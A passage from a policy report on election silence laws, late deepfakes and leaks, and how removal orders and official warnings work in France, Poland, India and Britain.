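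Tódová filed a criminal complaint. In January 2024 the prosecutor's office refused to open an investigation because, by her account, there was no recognisable crime. Harabin told Kőváry Sólymos that he didn't remember sharing anything of the kind.

The same weakness appeared in the presidential election in spring 2024. The Slovak fact-checking group Demagog told ODIHR that false and misleading information had increased during the silence, although ODIHR's report gives no figures. Observers also heard of paid posts on Facebook and Instagram against the candidate Ivan Korčok during the silence. The ban plainly covered paid posts, unlike organic ones.

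### France, 2017: a leak that needed journalists

On the evening of Friday 5 May 2017, about a day and a half before polls opened in the French presidential run-off, anonymous users posted a large collection of stolen emails and files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. His team issued a statement a few minutes before the election silence began at midnight, saying that hackers had taken the material and that whoever released it had mixed false documents with real ones.

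French law forbade electoral propaganda, including online, from midnight, but it did not forbid news reports. On the Saturday, the commission supervising the presidential campaign nevertheless asked the media not to report the leak's contents, and warned that spreading false information could be a crime. The main French news organisations largely followed the request. Le Monde said it would not publish the contents before the vote.

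Silence worked against the attacker here because the leak consisted of thousands of emails. Emails in that quantity do little damage until someone reads them, finds the incriminating ones and explains them to the public, whereas listeners can understand the accusation in a two-minute recording without help. The journalists best placed to explain the emails had agreed to wait. Social media users spread the leak widely, but without the press they had little to say about its contents.

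The timing also favoured Macron, because his campaign could still answer in the last hours before midnight, while his opponent Marine Le Pen's campaign could not lawfully use the material afterwards. A separate French rule forbids candidates to raise a new point of controversy so late that opponents cannot respond before the campaign ends. That rule addresses late attacks much more directly than a general ban on campaigning, but it does not bind anonymous leakers.

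Macron won with 66% of the vote, slightly more than the last polls had suggested. It is impossible to say how much the silence helped him, since he already led by more than 20 points and the files contained no obvious scandal. If they had contained proof of a serious crime, the same restraint would have kept voters from learning about it before they voted.

### Buenos Aires and Ireland, 2025: fake withdrawals

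Two fakes in 2025 instead claimed that a candidate was no longer standing. This kind of claim is unusually easy to check because the candidate and the election authority both know the answer, so nobody has to analyse a voice or track down a witness. It also stops being convincing once a voter sees the candidate's name on the ballot and asks about it. The attacker relies on people hearing the claim but not the denial before they vote.

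The city of Buenos Aires elected part of its legislature on Sunday 18 May 2025. The evening before, during Argentina's campaign silence, a fake video on X showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party was withdrawing its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato. The fake Macri asked her supporters to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. Macri and Lospennato denied the claim, and the city's electoral tribunal ordered X to remove the video.

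The silence did not stop people from spreading the video. It also complicated the victims' reply, because telling supporters on the eve of a vote that Lospennato was still a candidate is hard to separate from asking for their support. Adorni came first with about 30%, and Lospennato was third with about 16%. That 14-point gap is far too large to attribute to one video on the last evening. But Adorni led the second-placed candidate, Leandro Santoro, by under three points, so a modest transfer of Lospennato's voters could have affected who came first, though no study has shown that such a transfer happened.

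In the week of Ireland's presidential election on Friday 24 October 2025, a fake video made to look like a news bulletin from RTÉ, the public broadcaster, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. Connolly condemned the video on the Wednesday, and Meta removed it from Facebook. She won the election with about 63% of the vote.

Silence rules did not affect that exchange. Ireland's traditional moratorium applied only to broadcasters and began at 2 pm on the day before voting, so even under that rule radio and television had a full day to tell people that Connolly was still in the race. RTÉ also had its own reason to say so, because the fake used its name and its presenters' faces.

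## How far silence laws could be enforced online

Poland's election silence lasts 45 hours, from midnight on Friday night until the polls close at 9 pm on Sunday. It binds ordinary people as well as parties, online and offline. The day after the first round of the presidential election on Sunday 18 May 2025, police headquarters announced that officers had recorded 327 breaches. These included torn-down and defaced posters and a man waving a candidate's flag, according to Notes from Poland's *Three quarters of Poles want to keep election silence law banning campaigning* (2025), so online campaigning made up only part of the total.

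The total is also small, at about one case for every 90,000 registered voters. During the same 45 hours, coded messages of support for candidates drew hundreds of thousands of views, according to Instytut Monitorowania Mediów's *Kandydaci w mediach [12.05–18.05]* (2025), a press release the media-monitoring company issued with the Polish fact-checking group Demagog. The police figure covers only breaches that somebody reported or an officer noticed, so it is a poor measure of how many people obeyed the law.

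To enforce a silence law against a post, somebody has to notice it, decide that it counts as campaigning, find out who published it and act before the polls close. Slovak authorities never identified the maker of the Šimečka recording. Other countries have had trouble with much simpler cases, where everybody knew who had posted.

### When an ordinary post counts as campaigning

During one Polish presidential election, police in Kielce received a report that a social media user had named the candidate they would not be voting for, according to Radio Kielce's *Trzy przypadki złamania ciszy wyborczej w regionie*. Poland forbids campaigning "in any form" during the silence, as the electoral commission (Państwowa Komisja Wyborcza) explained before the 2023 election in *Wyjaśnienia Państwowej Komisji Wyborczej w sprawie tzw. ciszy wyborczej i referendalnej*. But campaigning means publicly urging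 people to vote a certain way, and someone who announces their own choice hasn't obviously urged anyone else to follow it.

In its report on the 2025 presidential election, *Sprawozdanie z wyborów Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej* (2025), Poland's electoral commission, Państwowa Komisja Wyborcza, reminded the public that electoral bodies do not assess breaches of the election silence and that people should take complaints to the police or prosecutors. The decision therefore falls first to a local police officer on a weekend, and a judge may rule on it months later.

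Until 2016, Slovenian authorities took a broad ban literally, prosecuting and fining people for praising or criticising candidates during the silence on social media, in online forums and even in restaurants. That year the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a person who had written "Great interview! Worth reading!" on Facebook. It held that not every opinion is propaganda and defined the term more narrowly.

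Slovenia's old approach is the best evidence that a state can enforce silence online, at least against residents who post under their own names. For more than two decades, voters and the media largely avoided talking about politics on election day and the day before. But the threat of a fine worked best on people who were easy to find and had little influence. The 2016 ruling removed much of the burden on ordinary speech. It doesn't clearly protect deepfakes, since a fabricated recording is not an opinion, but the authorities would still have to find whoever made one.

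Italy's election silence law predates the internet and does not mention it. On the day before the vote and on voting days, the 1956 act forbids rallies, propaganda meetings in places open to the public and putting up new posters. Parliament extended the ban to broadcasters in the 1980s but never to social media. In its *Segnalazione al Governo* (2023), the communications regulator Agcom asked the government to add an explicit reference to the internet and social networks.

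For now, Agcom, Italy's communications regulator, reasons that an open social media profile is a "virtual square" where the 1956 ban on rallies applies. In criminal cases between 2014 and 2017, Italy's highest court likewise treated social media pages as public places. The analogy works reasonably well for a party leader with a public page and a large following, but it is weaker for a post that a few dozen people read and fails for a closed group.

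Italian politicians have posted online during the election silence even though the law is unclear. Centro per la Riforma dello Stato's *Silenzio elettorale* (2021) reports that the leader of the League did so on Facebook in October 2021, and remarks that anyone can break the silence online without worry. Even a successful prosecution would bring only a small fine, which is still set in lire at 200,000 to 2 million (about €103 to €1,033). Local prefects impose the fine because Agcom has no authority over the silence.

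Resharing makes silence laws even harder to enforce. Someone who reshares a post may agree with it, mock it or want to warn friends about it, and the reshare alone doesn't show which. Reshares also add up quickly. By November 2023, users had reshared Peter Marček's posts of the fake Šimečka recording 3,236 times. If just a tenth of those reshares fell within the Slovak silence period, and the police had opened a case for each, one politician's posts would have led to about as many cases as there were in all of Poland in May 2025.

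### Posts that were already there

Most silence laws allow campaign posters to stay up if they were put up before the silence began. Italy bans only new posters. In Poland, people may not drive a vehicle covered in campaign posters during the silence but may leave it parked, according to Polskie Radio (2025).

The same principle is harder to apply online, where readers keep finding old material. On Friday 30 May 2025, the day before the silence for the Polish run-off began, a local news site published an article about people in the town of Stalowa Wola encouraging others to vote for Karol Nawrocki. That Sunday, somebody reported the site to the regional electoral office for a suspected breach of the silence. Like a poster put up on the Friday, the article predated the silence, but a voter could still come across it for the first time on polling day through a search engine or a friend's link.

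Canada's election law bans election advertising on polling day until the polls close, but exempts messages placed on the internet before the ban began and not changed since. Candidates therefore do not have to delete a whole campaign's material overnight, and an advertisement placed on the Sunday can stay online throughout a Monday election.

That exemption helps late attackers. Someone who publishes a fake an hour before the silence starts breaks no silence rule, and the fake stays up, but any new reply from the target may count as campaigning. Emmanuel Macron's campaign avoided this problem in 2017 by releasing its statement minutes before midnight. Banning people from leaving old posts up would close the gap, but it would also require millions of them to search their own pages for anything political.

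Scheduled posts make deliberate violations even harder to identify. Arkadiusz Myrcha, a Polish deputy justice minister, published a graphic supporting Rafał Trzaskowski on X during the silence in May 2025, then deleted it and blamed an error in loading the graphics. Piotr Głowski, a member of parliament from the same party, deleted a post that morning and also blamed a technical error. Either explanation may be true, but a scheduling mistake and a deliberate post look the same from the outside.

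### Coded speech

People in Poland publish leaked exit polls disguised as food prices, a practice known as *bazarek*, or "little market". Each food stands for a candidate, and its price is the candidate's share of the vote. Publishing a poll during the silence carries a fine of 500,000 to 1 million złoty (up to about US$265,000). The practice still continues because a prosecutor would have to prove which food stood for which candidate and that the price came from a poll.

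A fake exit poll is especially hard to refute when the law bans publishing exit polls before voting ends. Anyone can invent figures, and the users who share them cannot check them. A polling company can say that the figures are not its own, but it commits a crime if it publishes the real ones before the polls close.

In May 2025, users posted coded messages of support about Prince Polo, a chocolate wafer, to back Trzaskowski, roller skates (*wrotki*) to back Nawrocki and Mentos sweets to back Sławomir Mentzen. On the Saturday evening, Prime Minister Donald Tusk posted a verse from Deuteronomy about lending to one's brother at usurious interest. Critics saw a reference to Nawrocki, who faced a scandal over lending money at a high rate to an elderly disabled man. The post named no candidate, and quoting the Bible gave Tusk a strong defence.

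Officials can deal with coded campaigning more easily in person than online, where nobody can ask thousands of people to take down coded posts about chocolate wafers. On the day of the Polish run-off, voters in Warsaw phoned to complain that two members of a polling station commission were wearing necklaces that looked like red beads, which the callers took for a campaign symbol. The electoral code doesn't cover what commission members wear, but officials asked them to take the necklaces off. According to the electoral commission, they did so immediately.

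Using code makes a campaign message less persuasive. A voter who doesn't follow politics closely won't connect a pair of roller skates with a candidate, so the message mostly reaches people who have already made up their minds. These users kept campaigning under the ban, but it pushed them into a form that probably wins few votes. Someone who makes a deepfake anonymously doesn't need to disguise the message this way.

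### Anonymous accounts, foreign accounts and private messages

The Italian regulator Agcom ran into the problem of anonymous accounts while enforcing a different rule, a ban on publishing polls in the last 15 days before a vote. When a newspaper or broadcaster breaks that ban, Agcom orders it to publish a notice admitting the breach. On social media, Agcom could find no equivalent of a responsible editor to receive such an order. It could only make requests, an approach it calls moral suasion.

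For cases where it cannot identify who published a poll, Agcom suggested first sending a reminder through the platform's contact points and then, for serious and repeated breaches, having the platform block or remove the content. This would work without knowing the author's name, so it suits an anonymous deepfake better than any fine. However, it would remove the post rather than punish the person responsible, and it only helps if the platform acts within hours.

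Accounts run from abroad raise the question of whether a silence law applies outside the country, as well as who runs them. Sylwester Marciniak, the head of Poland's electoral commission, said that a person in Poland who presents poll results on foreign television breaks the law even though the programme is broadcast abroad. He left the question of someone who publishes polls from outside Poland to law enforcement, according to Radio Kraków's *Bez wieców i sondaży od północy w całej Polsce cisza wyborcza*. Spain bans the publication of polls in the last five days before a vote, but for years a newspaper in neighbouring Andorra has published them instead.

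Silence laws are harder to enforce against an account run by a foreign government or a hired company than against Andorra's newspaper, which has a name and an office that the account may lack. Police would normally need records from a platform in one country to identify a user in another, and such requests take far longer than 45 hours. Foreign media can also add to the attack, as the Russian channel Rossiya 1 did before the Slovak vote.

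Private messages are harder to police than public posts. On services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp, only the sender and recipients can read a message, so the company can't search chats for a known fake. The authorities learn of it only if a recipient shows it to them.

People who send private messages can sometimes be identified. The candidate in Štefanovce who messaged voters during the Slovak silence was easy to identify because the messages were meant to show voters who was asking. Agcom cites a similar Italian case under the rule that stops public bodies from publicising their work during a campaign. In 2020 an administrative court in Lazio treated messages from a WhatsApp number as official communication because the municipality listed that number on its own page. Both senders had made their identity known, but someone who forwards an anonymous clip to a family group leaves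 no such link, and few people would want the police to read family chats to find one.

### Penalties that arrive after the vote

No court or regulator in the cases below finished its work before the polls closed.

| Breach | Outcome | Time from breach to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, November 2000: a resident of British Columbia posts early results online | The Supreme Court upholds the ban; the fine was C$1,000 | More than six years |
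| Mexico, June 2021: about a hundred influencers praise one party | The party is liable for a fine of about 41 million pesos and loses its broadcast spots for a year | Under two months |
| Slovakia, March 2025: a candidate in Štefanovce sends messages to voters | The court finds a breach and leaves the result in place | Three months |
| Australia, May 2025: a television station runs 23 election advertisements | The regulator announces a breach | Five months |

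Mexico acted fastest and imposed the heaviest penalty. Its silence period covers polling day and the three days before it. In June 2021, influencers used Instagram to praise the Green party's proposals in similar words. Their posts looked organic because no money had passed through Instagram's advertising system, but the electoral authority concluded that they were a paid campaign and fined the party roughly US$2 million.

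By then the party had received its votes, and it kept its seats. Many of the posts were Instagram stories, which disappear after 24 hours unless the user saves them, so there was little left to remove by the time anyone had investigated. Celebrities had also tweeted support for the party during the silence before the 2015 election, and the trouble that followed evidently didn't deter it from trying again. A party that expects to gain seats may treat a fine as a campaign expense.

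Agcom describes the same weakness in Italy's rules on fair access to the media. When a broadcaster breaks them in the last days of a campaign, there is no time left to restore the balance, and the law sets no specific penalty for the breach itself. Agcom can fine a broadcaster only for ignoring an order, and that procedure ends long after the election. Italy's highest administrative court ruled in January 2023 that lack of time does not give the regulator powers the law has not granted. Agcom has asked for the power to fine breaches in the final week.

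Poland's penalties for campaigning during the silence are too small to deter it. Polskie Radio reported that people who campaign or publish polls during the silence risk fines of up to 1 million złoty, but fines of that size apply only to polls. According to *PKW*, a notice to voters from Państwowa Komisja Wyborcza, publishing a poll is a crime, while campaigning is a petty offence. Polish courts can generally fine someone no more than 5,000 złoty for a petty offence. Radio Kielce's *Łamanie ciszy wyborczej* reports that police in one region treated most of their reports from the silence as petty offences, including some about posts that urged a vote for a particular candidate.

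Annulling the election would be a much stronger sanction, but it requires evidence that hardly ever exists. In *I NSW 5628/25*, a voter asked Poland's Supreme Court (Sąd Najwyższy) to annul the 2023 parliamentary election because television channels and websites had published exit polls at 9 pm while people in some places were still voting. The voter argued that fewer than 100 votes had decided seats in many constituencies, so nobody could be certain that the exit polls had made no difference. That uncertainty exists after almost any breach in a close election. The Slovak judges in the Štefanovce case asked instead whether the messages could have changed votes.

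A quick complaint can still have some effect without any penalty. On the Saturday evening before one Polish local run-off, police received a report that a social media profile was showing a photograph of a campaign banner. The photograph had gone by Sunday, as Radio Kielce's *Kradzież banerów i niszczenie plakatów* reports. The user may have heard about the complaint or had second thoughts. Either way, the breach ended before voting did, whereas the fines in the table did not end breaches in time.

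### Why Canada dropped its ban on early results

Canada is the clearest case of a government abandoning an election blackout because of the internet. From 1938, it banned anyone from publishing results from one part of the country in another where people were still voting, a narrower restriction than a campaign silence. The aim was to stop results from the Atlantic provinces from influencing voters in British Columbia, where the polls once closed four hours later.

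Paul Bryan, who lived in British Columbia, deliberately broke the ban at the 2000 election by posting Atlantic results on a website. A court fined him C$1,000. One appeal court overturned his conviction and another restored it. In 2007 the Supreme Court upheld the ban by five to four.

That victory did not make the ban easier to enforce. At the 2011 election, an account that had campaigned against the law encouraged people to publish results under the hashtag #tweettheresults, which became the leading topic on Twitter that night. The account went offline to avoid legal trouble. Some users posted results with the numbers blacked out. A switching error caused CBC Television, the public broadcaster, to show its election coverage across the country for about ten minutes. Elections Canada, the federal election agency, said it would act on complaints, but CBC never faced charges.

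In January 2012 the government announced on Twitter that it would repeal the ban. Tim Uppal, the minister responsible, called it "out of place and unenforceable", and the chief electoral officer had also recommended repeal. Parliament passed the repeal in June 2014.

Canada could give up its ban on reporting early results with little loss, because it had staggered voting hours since 1996. Most polling stations closed at about the same time, and late voters could learn the results from fewer than a tenth of constituencies. The staggered hours achieved most of the ban's purpose without restricting speech. No equally simple measure could replace campaign silence in protecting voters from a late falsehood.

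Canada also kept its ban on advertising on polling day. The ban does not cover individuals who post their own political views online for non-commercial reasons, and on the internet it generally applies only to messages that someone paid to place. Parliament thus gave up trying to control what millions of people post, and kept a rule for parties and companies, whose advertising purchases leave records.

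### Abolish the rule or keep it

According to Marcin Kostecki of Demagog, Poland's electoral commission wrote in March 2024 that new media were turning election silence into a fiction, and recommended abolishing the silence. Kostecki said the 2025 election had provided many new arguments for the commission's view, and reminded the politicians who had ignored the law that they could always change it. In *Rekomendacje RPO zmiany w prawie wyborczym* (January 2026), the country's human rights ombudsman (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich) also proposed changes to the silence rules.

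Most Poles disagree with the commission. In a survey taken around the first round in 2025, 76.2% wanted to keep the silence and 12.8% wanted to scrap it. This suggests that people value a quiet weekend even if it isn't completely quiet, though it doesn't show that the rule works.

In WBJ's *Experts Clash Over Whether Electoral Silence Still Protects Voters* (2025), Jacek Haman, of the University of Warsaw, accepts that people break electoral silence on social media but argues that it still spares less engaged voters from last-minute pressure. The behaviour of Polish campaigners gives this some support. Myrcha and Głowski took their posts down. Janusz Cieszyński, an opposition politician, wrote that a campaign's agency had switched off its paid advertisements after noticing that they were still running. He was attacking Tusk at the time and had no reason to flatter the other side. Politicians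 who hide their message in a Bible verse also reach fewer people than they would with a television advertisement.

The same partial obedience gives an unfair advantage to parties with large online followings, which can keep campaigning when parties that depend on local television cannot. In Italy, party leaders post propaganda on election day while the authorities enforce the silence strictly on traditional media, as La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Nell'epoca dei social la par condicio è anacronistica* complains.

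Neither side can settle the argument with police and regulatory records, because counts of complaints do not measure compliance or show whether silence affects turnout, what voters know or how they vote. A better test of compliance would compare the volume and reach of political posts just before and just after the silence begins, separately for parties, advertisers and ordinary users. To learn how silence affects votes, researchers would need something closer to an experiment, such as a country changing the length of its silence in some regions but not others.

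Even without such a study, though, it is fairly clear that a silence law helps people who spread late fakes. Those who obey the law are identifiable people and companies with licences and advertising accounts. Their compliance serves the aims of calm and equal spending reasonably well, but it also holds back the broadcasters and candidates best placed to expose a fake. An attacker who ignores the silence benefits from this, as the earlier worked example showed.

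Magdalena Musiał-Karg, of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, considers election silence nearly impossible to enforce online. She would keep the ban inside polling stations, allow online campaigning and require clearer labels on sponsored content. Under her proposal, the target of a deepfake could answer it online up to the last minute without worrying whether a denial counts as campaigning. The labels would do little against the deepfake, because its maker can spread it without paying for sponsorship.

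## Fast removal orders and official warnings

A removal order is a binding instruction from a court or authority to take down a particular piece of content, usually within hours. It doesn't depend on finding the author, and unlike an election silence, it leaves everybody else free to campaign. But somebody first has to find the fake, prove that it is false and persuade an official to act, which leaves less time to rebut it before the vote.

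### One complaint, hour by hour

A fake recording of the candidate Michal Šimečka appeared 43 hours before the polls opened. The table gives estimates of how many hours a candidate in the same situation would need to have the recording removed under French, Polish and Indian procedures.

| Step | France | Poland | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the fake | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The candidate and experts gather proof that it is false | 6 | 6 | 6 |
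| Lawyers file a complaint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A court or authority decides | 48 | 24 | 6 |
| The order reaches the right company | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The platform removes the post | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **63** | **39** | **21** |
| Time left before polls open | None (20 hours late) | 4 | 22 |

Only some of these numbers come from law. The decision times for France and Poland are the longest the law allows. India gives platforms three hours to obey an order, and the table uses that figure for all three countries. India's Election Commission has no deadline for deciding, so six hours is a guess at a quick decision. The first three steps add up to ten hours because AFP published its check of the Slovak clip in just under ten, which was unusually fast.

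Courts can also rule before their deadlines. The Buenos Aires tribunal took only hours to order X to remove the fake Macri video. But the steps besides the ruling take 15 hours in this example, so even if a judge ruled instantly, a fake released at 8 pm on the eve of the vote would stay online until 11 am on polling day.

By the time an order takes effect, most of the people who will ever see a post have already seen it. If reposts keep declining with the 6.25-hour half-life cited earlier for X, a post gets 90% of its reposts within 21 hours. New copies start the process again, as when Peter Marček posted the Slovak clip from Telegram on Facebook. An order is therefore often more useful against copies than against the original post.

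How well a removal order works depends on what it covers. If it lists web addresses, it does not cover a copy that someone uploads ten minutes later. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that national courts may also order a platform to remove identical copies of unlawful content. Even then, the candidate needs a separate order against each platform, and these orders do not stop copies from spreading by chain email.

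In Poland, an appeal can add up to 48 hours, because the losing side has 24 hours to file and the appeal court has another 24 to rule. If a court wrongly banned a genuine recording 34 hours after it appeared, as in the table, the appeal ruling might come at hour 82, long after the vote.

### France: 48 hours and a narrow test

President Emmanuel Macron announced a law against false information in January 2018, eight months after hackers leaked his campaign's emails, according to the Centre de Recherche de l'École des Officiers de la Gendarmerie Nationale, a police research centre. The Senate rejected the bill, which its law committee had examined in the Sénat's *N° 667 (avis) et N° 668 (rapport)* (2018), but the National Assembly passed it in the final vote. Under the Journal officiel's *LOI n° 2018-1202 du 22 décembre 2018* (2018), prosecutors, candidates, parties and anyone else with a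 legal interest can ask a judge to stop the spread of a false claim. The judge must rule within 48 hours and can order platforms or, failing that, internet providers to take any necessary and proportionate measures.

Several conditions apply:

- The request must come during the election period, which starts three months before the first day of the month of the vote.
- The claim must be an inaccurate or misleading allegation of fact that is likely to distort the vote.
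- Somebody must be spreading it deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means.
- It must be on an online service open to the public, which leaves out private messages.

The procedure covers national and European elections but not municipal ones. A companion law, which the Conseil constitutionnel reviewed in *Décision n° 2018-774 DC* (2018), extends it to presidential elections.

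The Council upheld the procedure in December 2018 but narrowed it further. A judge may act only against claims that can be objectively shown to be false, which excludes opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and exaggerations. Both the falsity and the risk to the vote must also be manifest, meaning obvious without a long inquiry.

Few people have used the law. Two Communist politicians brought the best-known case in May 2019, partly to test the new procedure. They asked a Paris court to order Twitter to remove a tweet by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner. He had written that people attacked a Paris hospital during the May Day protests, when protesters had in fact entered its grounds. The court refused, holding that Castaner had exaggerated real events and that nobody had shown that the tweet was spread by artificial or automated means. The politicians had sued Twitter's French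 subsidiary, which did not run the service, and the case could go ahead only because the Irish company that did run it chose to join. The ruling came 16 days after the tweet because the court's 48-hour deadline starts only when a request is filed.

The court was probably right about the tweet, but the same test would exclude many deepfakes because the law requires artificial spread, not just artificial content. Harabin and Marček posted the Šimečka recording from their own accounts, and ordinary users reshared it. Without evidence of bots or paid promotion, a French judge would have had little basis for an order. The judge would also have had to find that the clip posed an obvious risk to the upcoming vote, even though nobody could measure its audience.

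### Poland: a ruling in 24 hours

Poland's procedure is older, faster and much broader. A candidate or election committee can complain that campaign material contains untrue information, and a regional court has 24 hours to decide. The court can ban further distribution, confiscate the material, and order a correction, a reply, an apology or a payment of up to 100,000 złoty to charity. The complainant does not have to show that the claim is spreading widely or that it could distort the vote.

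The Polish law is more useful than one that only allows removal, because courts can also order a correction, which can reach people who have already heard the false claim. In September 2018, a month before local elections, the Warsaw appeal court ordered Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki to correct a statement about spending on local roads. Opposition politicians won the order only after a lower court had rejected the complaint, so the speed of the appeal mattered.

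A 24-hour ruling can also go badly wrong. Zenon Brzeziński, a candidate in the 2006 local elections, published a booklet that criticised members of the outgoing local council. The court acted under the 24-hour rule and banned further distribution of the booklet (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Brzeziński v Poland*). It also made him apologise, publish a correction on the front pages of two local newspapers and pay money to a charity (ECHRCaseLaw, *Brzeziński v. Poland*).

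In July 2019 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that this had violated Brzeziński's freedom of expression. The judges accepted that a state may act against false information about candidates to protect the quality of debate before a vote. However, the Polish courts had treated Brzeziński's statements as lies almost immediately and expected him to prove they were true. The Strasbourg judges thought the booklet stayed within the exaggeration and provocation normal in local politics. The combined severity of his penalties was another factor in their ruling against Poland.

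As Voorhoof (2019) notes in *European Court of Human Rights*, this was a judgment by a committee. Committees are small panels that handle cases where the law is already settled. In 2007, the Court had warned in *Kwiecień v. Poland* that the need for speed in election disputes should not unduly weaken defendants' rights. The Court did not say in either judgment that 24 hours is always too short. A court deciding whether Šimečka really made a phone call faces a narrower question than one judging a booklet full of political criticism, and can answer it faster without being unfair.

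Brzeziński waited almost 13 years for the ruling. By then it could do nothing for his 2006 campaign.

The Polish procedure also depends on having somebody to take to court. It works against a prime minister or a candidate with a booklet. When an anonymous account posts a deepfake, there is nobody to answer the complaint, publish the correction or pay the charity. A ban on distribution addressed to an unknown person does not by itself oblige a foreign platform to act.

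### India: three hours after the order

India started with an election silence and added removal deadlines later. Breaking the 48-hour silence in section 126 of its election law carries up to two years in prison, but the section does not mention social media. The silence also applies only in constituencies that are about to vote. In April 2026, Assam voted while campaigning continued in West Bengal and Tamil Nadu, which voted later that month. A post from Chennai, the capital of Tamil Nadu, could be lawful there and still appear on phones in an Assam constituency under silence.

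A committee of the Election Commission recommended in January 2019 that parliament extend section 126 to online media. Parliament has not done so. Instead, the large platforms signed a voluntary code before that year's general election and promised to process the Commission's reports of silence breaches within three hours.

The Commission later counted 909 posts that platforms had removed during the 2019 election, 650 of them on Facebook. Of those 650, 555 were political posts or advertisements published during the silence, and only 43 were misinformation aimed at voters. The code was therefore used mainly to enforce the silence, which is easier than judging truth because an official needs to know only when a post was published and roughly what it is about.

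In *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms*, published on 6 May 2024, the Election Commission of India told parties not to publish deepfakes and to remove any within three hours of learning of them. In 2026 it told platforms to act within three hours of receiving a report of misleading or unlawful AI-made content.

The government also changed the binding rules for platforms, with effect from 20 February 2026, according to JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a law firm's note. Platforms must now remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or a notice from an authorised official, down from 36 hours. Platforms that don't comply risk losing their legal protection against liability for what users post.

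All these deadlines start when somebody gives notice, and the steps before that can take far longer. On Sunday 5 May 2024, the Congress party in Karnataka complained about an animated video on the ruling party's X account, which showed Congress leaders favouring Muslims over other groups. On Monday, while the complaint was pending, the Commission announced its three-hour rule for parties. It ordered the video's deletion on Tuesday, as JURIST's *India ruling party deletes X post targeting Muslims after Election Commission order* (2024) reports. Part of Karnataka was voting that day. The sequence took this long even though the video was a cartoon from a known account, so nobody needed to establish whether the footage was real.

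For the 2026 state elections, the Election Commission of India reported that officials had identified and acted on more than 11,000 posts between 15 March and 19 April, or about 300 a day. Deccan Chronicle's *Assembly Polls* notes that West Bengal and Tamil Nadu had not yet voted, so this was not a final count. The figure includes police cases, clarifications and rebuttals as well as removals, and covers threats to public order and breaches of the campaign code as well as falsehoods. The Commission did not say how many of the posts were AI-made, or how many the platforms removed and how quickly.

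According to the same press note, officials resolved about 96% of 323,099 complaints from the public within 100 minutes. People sent these through an app for reporting breaches of the campaign code, mostly with photos or videos taken on the spot. Early in the 2024 general election, nearly three quarters of the app's complaints were about illegal hoardings and banners. An official can deal with a banner by going to look at it, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast anyone can judge a deepfake.

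A monitoring group based in the Netherlands also complained of inaction, listing 119 alleged breaches of the campaign code in Assam that it said nobody had acted on. The Commission's total of 11,000 posts isn't enough to judge whether enforcement was fair, because it doesn't show which parties the posts favoured or harmed. Fairness matters more for removal orders than for most election rules, since an official can help a party by handling its complaints faster than its opponents', even if every decision is correct.

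Indian officials expect the volume to rise. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports one official's prediction of 100 to 150 deepfake videos a day as the 2027 state elections approach, partly intended to exhaust fact-checkers. That is fewer than the 300 posts a day of spring 2026, but checking a video takes longer than recognising a campaign post published during the silence. Another official worries that deepfakes in rural areas spread through forwarded WhatsApp messages and do their damage before anyone acts, which is harder to fix with any deadline.

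### Warnings instead of removal

A warning avoids several of these steps, because nobody has to prove that a post is unlawful, win an order or serve it on a company. In the Slovak case, a candidate alerted three hours after the clip appeared would have had 40 hours left to respond to the clip.

Britain's election regulator, which like New Zealand's is called the Electoral Commission, is building a system to do this. It ran a pilot from April to June 2026, around the 7 May elections in England, Scotland and Wales, with help from a Home Office innovation unit. The pilot looked for fake audio and video meant to mislead voters about the electoral process or to depict candidates falsely, and excluded material with a clear AI label. *Glasgow candidate’s ‘illustrative’ AI campaign videos don’t show real events* reports that the Commission told Full Fact the pilot would not have covered the candidate's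 videos, which were marked as "illustrative" AI scenes.

In *Fighting the Fakes* (Eichler, 2026), the Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, explains that the software scans posts and gives suspicious ones a confidence score, and that a human analyst then reviews every potential deepfake. If a post meets the threshold, staff notify the candidate or party. The Commission can also publicly correct false claims about the process, refer material to the police and ask a platform to take it down, but it cannot order removal. It aims to alert candidates within three hours of a fake being posted, which Rangarajan described as "the sort of time for it to go viral". This target is much harder to meet than India's three hours, because the time runs from when the fake goes online, before anyone has reported it.

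*UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the pilot analysed about three million posts. The software flagged 147, and after human review the Commission referred ten "really quite misleading" ones to platforms or the police. Two or three reviewers could handle a workload of that size. These counts do not show how many candidates were notified within three hours or how many deepfakes the software missed. In October 2026 the Commission was still developing the system.

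The pilot also had little to catch. Rangarajan said the ten posts had no great effect, and the Electoral Commission saw no significant deepfakes in the Scottish election. *Learning from the 2026 elections* (Lowther, 2026) summarises the Commission's report on the English elections, which found no evidence that political deepfakes were widespread, although about one in ten voters said they had seen one. A survey reported in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) put the figure at 30%, but it asked about any AI-made item on a candidate or politician, which would include obvious jokes. Neither survey can show how the system would perform if someone released fifty convincing fakes on the same evening.

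Alerts would probably help little-known candidates most. Journalists at Denník N called the Šimečka clip a hoax within about four hours of its first appearance, so an alert at three hours would have gained perhaps an hour. A council candidate with no press officer might not learn of a fake until a neighbour mentions it. British law also lets that candidate reply online until polls close, which Polish law does not clearly allow.

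A private alert leaves the candidate to decide whether replying would do more harm than good by spreading the clip. If the clip falsely announces that the candidate has withdrawn, a public warning from the election authority is usually better, because voters have reason to trust the authority. The warning has to identify the fake, which the Slovak police's warning did not do.

Officials are often reluctant to go further. Rangarajan says it is not the Commission's job to referee claims that candidates make about each other. In Canada, a panel of five senior civil servants can tell the public during a federal campaign about an incident that threatens a free and fair election, but it made no such announcement in 2019, 2021 or 2025. A high threshold protects officials from seeming to take sides, but voters may hear nothing about a fake that harms one candidate without threatening the whole election.

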